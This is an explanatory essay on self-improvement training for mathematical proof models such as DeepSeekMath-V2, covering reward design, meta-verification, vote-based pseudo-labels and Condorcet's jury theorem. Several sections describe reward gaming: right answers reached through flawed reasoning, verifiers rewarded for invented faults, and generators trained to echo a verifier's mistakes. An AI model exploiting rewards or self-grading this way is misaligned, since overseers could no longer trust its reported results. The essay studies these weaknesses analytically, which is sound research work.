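# Generator-verifier self-improvement cycles, majority voting and agreement with experts

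## Generators, verifiers and the shortage of labels

A generator-verifier cycle trains an AI system largely on judgements that the system itself produces. The generator, a model or one role of a model, writes candidate solutions to problems. The verifier judges whether each one is correct, and training makes the generator more likely to write the kind of solution that the verifier accepts. The improved generator then produces new solutions, some of them harder to judge, and labels for those solutions are used to retrain the verifier. Much of this work concerns mathematics. The models are large language models, like the one behind ChatGPT, and can respond differently each time they receive the same question.

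Labels are the weak point because someone has to establish which of the new solutions are right. At the start of such a project, human experts usually do this. When there aren't enough experts, developers can sample many answers or judgements from the model, combine them by vote and train on the result as if it were true. They may then compare some of these labels with experts' judgements and cite the agreement as a reason to trust the rest.

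*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of calculating a family's total restaurant bill for a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, plus a 20% tip. In two of three samples, the model added the dishes to $90 and reached $108 with the tip. In the third, it left out the appetizer and reached $96. The ground truth is whether a solution is in fact correct, regardless of who judges it. Here, $108 is correct and $96 is wrong. A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces and that training uses as if it were ground truth.

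Suppose the generator writes ten solutions, six valid and four flawed. The verifier, which has no reference solution to compare them with, accepts five of the valid ones and rejects three of the flawed ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of valid candidates it accepts, is 5/6 or 83%. Its true-negative rate, the share of flawed candidates it rejects, is 3/4 or 75%. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between these rates. For example, a verifier that accepted everything would be 60% accurate on this batch but catch no errors.

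### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning uses such judgements to train a model. The model samples several solutions to a problem, a reward function scores each one, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring solutions more likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches a known answer and 0 otherwise.

DeepSeekMath-V2, the central case in what follows, uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out in a survey of the field. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem and measures each reward *r*ᵢ against the group:

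*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive *A*ᵢ, the "advantage", more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely, while limiting how much a single update can change the model.

For the three restaurant solutions, the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, so the two correct solutions each get an advantage of about +0.71 and the wrong one gets about −1.41. If all three had earned the same reward, none would differ from the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. The formula works the same way whether the rewards come from an answer key, a verifier or a vote, and whether or not they are correct. If the label had been $96, the signs would flip, and the update would push the model away from the two correct solutions and towards the wrong one.

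### Right answers, wrong reasoning

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding the final answer took language models in about a year from poor results to near-maximum scores in contests such as AIME, an American competition with numerical answers. They still wanted another kind of reward, because a model can reach the correct answer through faulty logic or lucky errors, and because a theorem to be proved often has no final answer to match, so the proof itself has to be judged.

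A solution to the restaurant bill problem can reach the right answer by luck. It might work out the tip on the entrees alone, $16, and then misadd $90 and $16 to get $108. The two mistakes cancel, so the solution earns full reward. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists stranger cases. In one, the problem asks for the sum *m* + *n*, and the model finds the wrong pair but the right sum, because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29. In another, the model writes down a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and in the next line gives the correct answer, *x* = 73.

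In two studies of competition mathematics, at least half of the models' right answers came with flawed solutions. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had graduate students with competition experience read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on final-answer rewards. The models got 117 of 146 problems with a definite answer right, but the readers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those answers. The share was a little above half for problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad and zero out of 13 for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. The faults included guessing from a few examples, circular arguments and mishandled inequalities. Thirteen answers is a small sample, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) summarizes a similar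 result from Mahdavi and colleagues on 455 problems from the IMO shortlist. In that study, 12.5% of the right answers from OpenAI's o1 came with a fully correct solution, and none of DeepSeek-R1's did.

Those models are old, and the gap can be much smaller. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts check the arguments behind right answers to 112 recent competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its score when a valid proof was also required, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. The two models had scored about the same on final answers alone. So subtracting a fixed percentage from a final-answer score doesn't give a measure of reasoning, and a reward based on the final answer would be about the same for both models.

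In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), final answers improved steadily with model size, but the trend was much weaker when the steps also had to be valid. Logical gaps were the most common fault, with an average failure rate of 85% across models.

Final-answer rewards are still appropriate for some tasks. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) sensibly suggests rewarding outcomes where there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and rewarding the steps in most other cases. A diner who wants to know what to pay needs only the answer, $108, while a mathematician who wants to build on a theorem needs its derivation.

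### Why expert labels run short

Someone, then, has to read the argument. Dekoninck and colleagues give a good idea of what this takes. They recruited 13 judges, all of them former IMO contestants or people who had reached the last stages of their country's selection, who graded 5,062 model-written proofs in four weeks. The judges had official solutions where these existed, and for much of the project they also had machine-written summaries that flagged possible gaps. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

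(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

which gives *p* of about 5%. That is a low error rate for such work. It does depend on the independence, though. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error that both overlooked would have counted as agreement.

About 84% of those problems were at high-school level. Errors are harder to see in more advanced work. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs with expert graders, found many proofs in analysis (the theory behind calculus) that were well structured and plausible but contained a few subtle, fatal gaps. Such a proof may take an afternoon to reject, rather than the minute needed for a careless one. Shao and colleagues also found during training that manual labelling took longer as problems grew harder and errors subtler. The cycle thus makes its own labels more work to produce, since a better generator writes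 proofs whose faults are harder to find. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect reliable ground truth to become increasingly infeasible to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields.

The shortage of labels is already plain at the research frontier, and it is older than AI. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus long computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify it as a whole, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems at once. Several retractions and amendments followed, and one mathematician found the paper on a favourite problem of his unintelligible, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's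 latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Researchers think human checking could take years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

Proof assistants such as Lean can take over some of the reading by checking proofs mechanically, but a person or a model must first translate each proof into a formal language. Only about 300 of OpenAI's results had such a translation, and the translation itself needs checking. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code published with OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. Checking proofs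 in ordinary language still requires either expert readers, who are few, or model verifiers, which make mistakes.

### Two kinds of vote

Developers who choose the model can sample it many times and hope that its mistakes cancel out. They do this in two ways, both called "voting".

In an answer vote, the model attempts the problem many times, and its most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label. In the restaurant bill example, $108 wins by two to one. The vote ignores the reasoning, so the solution whose two mistakes cancelled out would count towards $108 and be rewarded along with the sound ones. As the number of attempts grows, the result approaches the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to give. The method needs answers that a program can compare, which is a problem for proofs because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common.

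In a verdict vote, a verifier judges a single candidate several times, and a rule such as a simple majority turns those judgements into one label. In eight readings, for example, the verifier might accept the candidate six times and reject it twice. This works for proofs, and Shao and colleagues scored proofs by a majority of eight such readings in one of their tests.

Answer votes and verdict votes fail on different errors. If most attempts forget the appetizer, an answer vote labels $96 correct and the one careful solution wrong. A verdict vote could still rescue that solution, because it judges each candidate separately. But if the verifier consistently overlooks some kind of fault, such as a tip calculated on the wrong amount, all eight readings will miss it. In both cases the model repeats the same error across samples, so more samples only make the wrong label look more certain. Dekoninck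 and colleagues found modest gains from verdict votes. A majority of five raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 against human grades from 89.3% to 90.8%, while the older GPT-4.1 slipped from 61.4% to 60.8%.

### Where the methods came from

The parts of the cycle appeared separately, over about a year. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a "generator" on grade-school problems, sampled 100 solutions to each one, labelled these by final answer alone and trained a "verifier" on the labels. On new problems the verifier ranked 100 solutions and the system returned the top one, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Some solutions labelled correct had flawed reasoning, and beyond 400 candidates performance began to fall, probably because the larger search found wrong solutions that the verifier ranked highly.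 Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting on answers, which needed no verifier and no training. They sampled 40 solutions and took the most common answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on the same set of grade-school problems. Later that year Huang and colleagues used the vote for training. They sampled 32 solutions per question, kept every one that reached the majority answer, "not necessarily a correct answer" as they noted, and trained the model on them. Accuracy on the grade-school set, with voting before and after, rose from 74.4% to 82.1% without human labels. The wrong labels did limited harm because on these questions wrong majorities tended to be smaller, so they added fewer solutions to the training data.

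That was arithmetic a bright twelve-year-old can do, with numbers for answers. Three years later, Shao and colleagues used repeated machine judgements to label olympiad proofs, and in the last two rounds of training these replaced human labels entirely. They said they trusted the labels because an expert audit had found that they agreed well with experts' own judgements, but they gave no figures. When can a vote replace an expert, and does a successful audit show that it can?

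## How DeepSeekMath-V2 alternates proof generation and verification

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a large language model for writing and checking proofs in ordinary language. In each iteration of training, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first, then used its scores as the reward for training the generator.

The method starts from the observation that people can find a mistake in a proof without having seen a correct one. If many attempts to find a mistake fail, the proof is more likely to be valid. Language models were poor at finding mistakes and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. So the developers needed a better verifier before they could use one to train a generator.

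### From contest problems to a first verifier

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured problems from olympiads, problems from the tests that countries use to select their teams, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs. It had not been trained specifically to prove theorems and tended to write short proofs with errors, so the researchers prompted it to revise its work over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs from fields such as algebra and number theory.

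The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap. Under the rubric, a solution that cites a paper for a result must still prove that result. Otherwise, a solution could avoid the whole difficulty of the problem by citing a theorem that contains it.

Suppose the task is to prove that *x*³ − *x* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *x*. The expression equals (*x* − 1) × *x* × (*x* + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers. At least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6. A proof with all these steps scores 1. A proof with the factorization but no explanation of why the product is "clearly" divisible by 6 might score 0.5. Checking only *x* = 1 to 10 and concluding that the claim always holds scores 0.

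The verifier receives only the problem and the proof. It has to go through the key or doubtful steps, describe any faults and end with a score. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for coming close to the expert:

score reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Here *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the verifier's. The verifier earns 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a miss by one level, and 0 for mistaking a fatally flawed proof for a perfect one. The developers multiply this reward by a format reward, which is 1 if the response contains the required phrases and a readable score, and 0 otherwise.

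The formula is symmetrical, so the verifier loses as much reward for accepting a worthless proof as for rejecting a perfect one, and neither strict nor lenient grading is favoured. Whether the trained verifier errs towards leniency therefore depends on the proofs it trains on and on which faults it can detect. The formula also makes 0.5 a safe guess, since that score always earns at least half the full reward.

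### Right scores with invented faults

Under the score reward, a verifier can earn the full reward for a wrong analysis. Suppose it reads the proof that tries only ten values of *x* and correctly gives it a score of 0, but its stated reason is that the proof miscalculates 10³ − 10 as 980. The proof actually has the right value, 990. The verifier still earns the full reward because its score matches the expert's. Final-answer rewards have the same weakness, since wrong reasoning can lead to a correct answer. A generator that revises its proof in response to this analysis would try to repair a correct calculation and leave the real gap unfixed.

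Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, which checks whether the faults a verifier reports exist and justify its score. Experts graded some of the first verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. An analysis earns 0 if every fault it reports is spurious and 0.5 if only some are. It also earns 0.5 if all the faults are real but it misdescribes the proof or gives a score that doesn't fit the faults. Otherwise it earns 1.

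The verifier's reward then became a product of three factors:

verifier's reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

For the invented miscalculation this gives 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Because the factors multiply, either baseless criticism or a score that is as far off as possible makes the product zero, whatever the other factors are. The developers trained the improved verifier on the experts' scores of proofs and their grades of analyses, so that one model could do both jobs.

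On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier had also supplied part of the training reward. If the verifier learns to satisfy it, its grades should rise whether or not a mathematician would agree that the analyses had improved by as much. Shao and colleagues don't report having experts grade the new analyses.

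Meta-verification is also designed not to catch faults that the verifier missed. Under the prompt in the paper's appendix, the meta-verifier must accept any analysis that reports no faults, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. This does no harm when an expert's score is available, because the score factor reduces the verifier's reward to zero if it gives 1 to a proof that the expert scored 0. Without an expert's score, the only protection against a missed fault is to have the verifier read the proof again.

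### A reward for proof and self-analysis

Shao and colleagues first trained the generator by rewarding each proof with the verifier's score. The generator could repair faults that the verifier pointed out, but when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore required a self-analysis after each proof, in the same format and under the same rubric as the verifier's analyses. The verifier scores the proof and also grades the self-analysis as a meta-verifier would. The two parts enter the reward with different weights:

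generator's reward = format reward × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-analysis score)

self-analysis score = (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × grade for the self-analysis

In this formula, *s* is the verifier's score for the proof and *s*′ is the score the generator gives its own proof. The table shows some cases, assuming that the format is right and that an analysis gets a grade of 1 if it cites only real faults or none, and 0 if it cites only invented faults.

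| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives itself 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Gives itself 0 for an invented fault | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Gives itself 0.5 for the real fault | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Gives itself 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Gives itself 0 for the real fault | 0.24 |
| 0 | Gives itself 1 | 0.00 |

A proof that the verifier accepts always gets a higher reward than one in which it finds faults, however good the self-analysis. If the generator can't find a valid proof, it gets a higher reward for reporting the gap than for claiming success. The generator therefore does best by looking for faults and fixing as many as possible before finishing. The developers put the rubric in the generator's prompt so that it could work towards the reward deliberately, and added a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

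Even a weight of 0.24 can matter a great deal on the hardest problems. Suppose the generator makes four attempts at a problem and the verifier gives all of them 0. If only the proof score counted, the four rewards would be equal and GRPO would get no training signal. But if the generator reports the real faults in two of its proofs and claims that the other two are correct, the rewards are 0.24, 0.24, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.12, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A group with two perfect proofs and two worthless ones, all with accurate self-analyses, would produce advantages of the same size. The model can therefore learn to assess its proofs on problems that it can't yet solve.

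The generator learns to agree with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier misses a fatal fault and gives the proof 1, a generator that also gives itself 1 earns the full reward, while one that detects the fault and gives itself 0 earns only 0.76. Training therefore discourages the generator from detecting faults that the verifier misses.

Later work suggests that a system can do well without the self-analysis reward. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system whose rewards largely follow DeepSeek's design, but with a weight of 1 for the proof and 0 for the self-analysis. The system reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 IMO. However, it used a different starting model and a large search with several versions of that model, so its success doesn't show how much the self-analysis reward contributed to DeepSeekMath-V2.

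### Where each role starts

In the first iteration, the verifier starts from a checkpoint (a copy of a model's parameters saved during training) of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp that had already been trained on examples of reasoning in mathematics and programming. After the verifier's training, the generator starts as a copy of it, including whatever the verifier has learned about faults, and is then trained to write proofs.

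The first verifier starts from the general model, but from the second iteration on, the verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines the previous iteration's proof-writing and verification skills. The developers made this checkpoint by rejection fine-tuning, which usually means sampling many responses, keeping those that pass a test and training the model to imitate them. The new verifier trains on the enlarged set of labelled proofs, the next generator starts as a copy of that verifier, and the cycle repeats. Shao and colleagues don't say how many iterations they ran.

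The generator and verifier are thus closely related throughout, and the finished model does both jobs. Practice in either role can help the other, but the two roles also share a source of mistakes. If the shared checkpoint treats a false lemma as true, the generator may use that lemma in a proof and the verifier may accept it.

Moshkov and colleagues also taught one model several roles, but by having it imitate examples written by a newer DeepSeek model. They kept 414,890 examples for training. About 70% were examples of checking (236,360 verifications of proofs and 52,016 meta-verifications), and the rest were proofs and revisions. To prevent wrong proofs from dominating, they kept all the valid verifications that gave a proof a score of 0.5 or 1, but only a sample of those that gave a 0.

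### The automated labelling rule

As the generator improves, the verifier misses more of the faults in its proofs on a single reading. Proofs with such faults are the most useful for training the next verifier, if someone can label them correctly. Human annotators labeled them at first. To speed up this work, Shao and colleagues gave the annotators several machine analyses of each proof, so they could check reported faults instead of searching for them.

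The developers noticed two things while doing this. More analyses made it more likely that at least one would catch a real fault. And checking a reported fault is simply meta-verification, which is easier than finding the fault and which models learn from fewer examples. That suggested that the model could take over the annotators' part too. The resulting rule has three settings, *n*, *m* and *k*:

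1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, and so gives a score of 0 or 0.5, the model makes *m* meta-assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that lowest score as its label.
4. If no reported fault survives in any of the analyses, the proof receives the label 1.
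5. In all other cases the developers discard the proof or send it to human experts.

In an invented example with *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, a proof that *x*³ − *x* is divisible by 6 correctly explains why the expression is even, but gives only ten examples to show divisibility by 3. Five of the eight analyses contain no objections and give the proof a score of 1. Two give it 0 because ten examples don't prove the claim for other numbers. The remaining analysis gives it 0.5 because the proof doesn't explain its factorization.

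Three of the eight analyses report faults, so the model makes 15 meta-assessments, five for each. All five confirm one of the analyses that gave 0, and four out of five confirm the other. The lowest score is therefore 0, with two valid analyses supporting it, which meets the threshold of *k* = 2. The label is 0 whether or not the meta-assessments confirm the analysis that gave 0.5. A simple majority vote would have labelled the proof valid by five to three.

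The same settings can lead to other outcomes:

| Scores in the eight analyses | What the meta-assessments find | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Five 1s, one 0.5, two 0s | Both 0s valid | 0 |
| Five 1s, three 0s | None of the 0s valid | 1 |
| Seven 1s, one 0 | The 0 valid | None: discard or send to experts |
| Four 1s, three 0.5s, one 0 | All the 0.5s valid, the 0 not valid | None: discard or send to experts |

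A complete proof might score 1 in five analyses and 0 in three others that rely on the false claim that three consecutive numbers can all be odd. Most meta-assessments reject that claim, so no reported fault is upheld and the proof is labeled 1.

In the case with seven 1s and one valid 0, only one analysis identifies the reliance on ten examples, and most meta-assessments agree with it. One valid analysis is too few for the label 0 when *k* is 2, but a confirmed fault rules out the label 1, so the proof gets no label. The proof in the last row also gets no label, because the rule, read literally, examines only the analyses with the lowest score. One baseless 0 therefore blocks the label 0.5, even though three valid analyses support it.

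In this verdict vote, a majority decides only whether a particular criticism holds, not whether the proof is valid. If *k* criticisms at the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score, however many readings were favourable. It is labelled 1 only if no criticism survives. Raising *n* gives the verifier more chances to catch a fault, but also more chances to report a fault that isn't there, which the meta-assessments then have to reject.

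Under this rule, every criticism goes through *m* meta-assessments, but an analysis that gives a proof a score of 1 goes through none. If the verifier consistently overlooks a gap in a proof, the proof therefore gets the label 1 without any meta-assessment. The next verifier then trains on this label as if an expert had given it, and the score reward penalizes any analysis that reports the gap.

Discarding proofs has a drawback too, because it can remove the hard cases that the developers wanted for training, such as a proof whose fault shows up in only one reading out of eight. Sending such a proof to an expert would keep it in the training data, but the last two iterations used no human labels, so the developers presumably discarded these proofs. They don't say what share of proofs they discarded. The verifier can still learn from faults that a single reading would probably miss, though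 perhaps not from the faults it finds hardest to detect.

Shao and colleagues describe the expert audit in a single sentence, reporting that the automated labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't say how many labels the experts checked, how they chose them or how often the experts agreed. They also don't give the values of *n*, *m* and *k*, or say whether a meta-assessment of 0.5 counts as confirming an analysis. None of these numbers appear in the paper's appendix, which contains prompts, or in the model card as copied on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-Math-V2* page. The inference folder in DeepSeek's official model repository holds only code for running the finished model. Outsiders can therefore follow the logic of the rule but can't tell how strictly DeepSeek applied it.

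### Who graded the results

DeepSeek's own verifier graded two of the tests, and human experts graded the rest.

| Test | Result for DeepSeekMath-V2 | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five fields | Its final verifier, by majority of 8 analyses |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rise as the model revises its proofs | Its final verifier, by majority of 32 analyses |
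| IMO 2025, 6 problems | 5 solved, 83.3% of the points | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024, 6 problems | 4 solved and 1 partly solved, 73.8% of the points | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024, 12 problems | 118 points out of 120 | Mathematical experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | 99.0% on the basic half, 61.9% on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |

The in-house problems are about as hard as those of China's national high-school league, and cover algebra, geometry, number theory, combinatorics and inequalities. Each model wrote eight proofs per problem and did not revise them. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator was trained to score well with earlier versions of the verifier that graded this test, while the models from OpenAI and Google were not. This gives DeepSeekMath-V2 an advantage of unknown size, so the comparison is weak evidence that its proofs were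 better.

For the shortlist problems, Shao and colleagues let the model revise its proofs. A single response can hold up to 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. On a hard problem, the generator may find faults in its proof but run out of room to fix them. Shao and colleagues fed the proof and its self-analysis back to the generator up to seven times, stopping early if the generator gave its proof a perfect score. They ran this process 32 times independently for each problem.

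The average score rose substantially as Shao and colleagues allowed more revisions. The proofs that the generator rated highest also did much better than the average proof. They conclude that the generator can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones. The test supports only the narrower claim that the generator's ratings predict the verifier's, which the reward had trained the generator to do. The score still goes up if the generator and verifier both overlook the same fault.

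The contest results are much stronger evidence because experts read the proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five problems at IMO 2025 and reached gold-medal level both there and on the 2024 CMO. On the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, the experts found 11 complete solutions and minor errors in the twelfth. The best human score that year was 90. In each contest, the experts read the proof that scored highest in the model's own search, so their grades measure the whole system, including its choice of which proof to present.

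Human-graded scores on IMO-ProofBench, a test from Google DeepMind, allow a comparison between DeepSeekMath-V2 and other systems. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports that DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 99.0% on the basic half, while no other model in the comparison scored above 89.0%. On the advanced half, Google's Gemini Deep Think led with 65.7% to DeepSeekMath-V2's 61.9%. DeepSeek's experts followed the test's grading guidelines, but they graded only their own company's model, and the other scores came from DeepMind's paper. The four-point gap on the 30 advanced problems could easily come from differences between graders. DeepSeekMath-V2's 37-point drop between the halves is too large to explain this way, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest IMO problems remain difficult for the model.

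### Searching until a proof passes 64 checks

The model earned its contest scores by generating and revising many proofs for each problem. The search begins with 64 proofs, and the model writes 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in total. The search ranks the proofs by their average score and keeps the best 64. It then pairs each proof with eight of its analyses, giving priority to those that report faults, and the model writes one revised proof for each pair, which adds 512 new proofs per round. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 of its analyses, or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also gets 64 analyses, as the stopping rule implies, a full round requires 32,768 analyses.

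This stopping rule is stricter than the labelling rule in one respect, because a single unfavourable analysis keeps the search going, even if its criticism is baseless. But it can miss faults in the same way. The final generator writes all the proofs and all the analyses, so 64 passing analyses may all overlook the same fault.

Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the generator typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is encouraging, because the search didn't accept every proof it produced. But the experts found only four problems across the three contests that the model hadn't fully solved (one at the IMO, two at the CMO and one on the Putnam), which is too few to show how often a wrong proof would pass all 64 checks.

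Moshkov and colleagues made this search depend less on a single model. Three versions of NVIDIA's model wrote the proofs, because a second version had solved problems that the first could not, while doubling the attempts of one version had added little. Two of the versions each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times. The six contest problems took about 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 hours of processor time. Official IMO graders awarded 30 points out of 42, one more than gold required and about two fewer than the system's verifiers had estimated.

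DeepSeek soon applied the training techniques to a general-purpose model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this version, called Speciale, which scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO 2025 problems. Others have since used Speciale to generate or select training data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that learned to write and verify proofs from about 410,000 proofs and 400,000 verifications generated by Speciale. Moshkov and colleagues used Speciale to pick out 9,597 training problems that their model could solve only some of the time. If Speciale consistently overlooks some kind of fault, other companies' models can learn to overlook it too.

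## When repeated votes are evidence of truth

Answer votes and verdict votes both depend on the idea that many unreliable judgements can add up to a reliable one. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about this idea for groups that choose between two alternatives by majority, as a jury chooses between "guilty" and "innocent".

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The modern statement of the theorem, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, has two premises. One is competence: each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half. The other is independence: learning that one voter is wrong gives no information about whether the others are. If both premises hold, the probability of a correct majority rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For *n* voters it is

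P(correct majority) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every *j* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* voters out of *n*. The formula gives these values:

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 10,001 | Almost 100% | 98% | Almost 0% |

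With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, about 61 are right on average. The number typically varies by about five either way, so it rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, most votes are usually wrong, and adding voters makes the majority less accurate at the same rate as it makes the 60% group more accurate.

Independence is the harder premise to meet. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they share evidence, assumptions or a noisy room. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to each other. If the available evidence makes the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong, and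 consulting more economists won't help.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume that votes are independent only given the problem and everything about it that affects all the voters. Voters' competence then varies from problem to problem. Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on an easy problem, and more likely to be wrong than right on a difficult one. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on each easy problem and wrong on each difficult one. Its overall accuracy approaches the share of easy problems (plus half the share of problems on which voters do exactly as well as a coin flip). If 80% of problems are easy and the rest difficult, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% as more voters are added.

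A large group can even do worse than a single voter. In one of their examples, each voter is right 99% of the time on half the problems, which are easy, and 49% of the time on the other half, which are slightly misleading. A single voter is right on 74% of all the problems. By the formula above, a majority of 101 voters is right on about 71% and a majority of 10,001 on about 51%, because a large group is almost certain to be wrong when each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do better if, roughly, voters are more often above 50% by any given margin than below it by the same margin. The example breaks that condition because voters are at 49% on half the problems and never at 51%.

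### Many samples from one model

This version of the theorem fits a language model better than it fits economists. When a developer samples a model many times on one problem, with the same prompt and settings, the software makes fresh random choices for each sample. The samples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the independence premise holds almost exactly. The competence premise may not hold, because it depends on how likely the model is to answer that particular problem correctly.

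Unlike a jury's vote, an answer vote also allows many alternatives, so the right answer can win with less than half of the samples if it gets more than any rival. Suppose a model answers the restaurant bill problem with $108 (the right total) in 40% of samples and $96 (which leaves out the appetizer) in 35%, with the rest scattered over many other sums. $108 wins roughly 70% of the time with 100 samples and about 97% of the time with 1,000. The vote needs more samples to settle on the model's most likely answer when the runner-up is closer.

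If 40% of samples instead give $96 and 35% give the correct answer, $108, a vote of 1,000 samples is right about 3% of the time, compared with 35% for a single sample. The vote picks the most common answer as reliably as before, but that answer is now wrong. More samples remove chance errors, such as an occasional slip in the addition, but not consistent ones.

As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of an answer vote over a set of problems approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Models with the same average accuracy can differ in that share. Suppose two models are each right in 60% of their samples on a set of yes-or-no problems. Model A is right 60% of the time on every problem, so a vote of 101 samples raises its accuracy to 98%. Model B always solves 60% of the problems and always fails the rest, so its accuracy stays at 60% with any number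 of samples.

Real models can be a lot like model B on yes-or-no judgements. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), 28 language models accepted or rejected 1,557 items: factual claims, solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, short programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged each item once with randomness turned off and three times with it on. The underlying correlation between a model's repeated votes had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, where 1 means that the votes are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Taking the majority vote of three samples from the same model reduced the combined measure of wrong acceptances and rejections by only 0.001.

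The samples are independent once the problem is fixed, but they are correlated across problems because one wrong vote is a sign that the item is hard for that model. Voting on answers can still help. Wang and colleagues gained 18 percentage points from a 40-sample vote on grade-school problems. Their model wrote out its reasoning and could go wrong in many ways, so its wrong answers were often split among several numbers, whereas wrong verdicts on a yes-or-no question always agree.

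### Errors that every sample repeats

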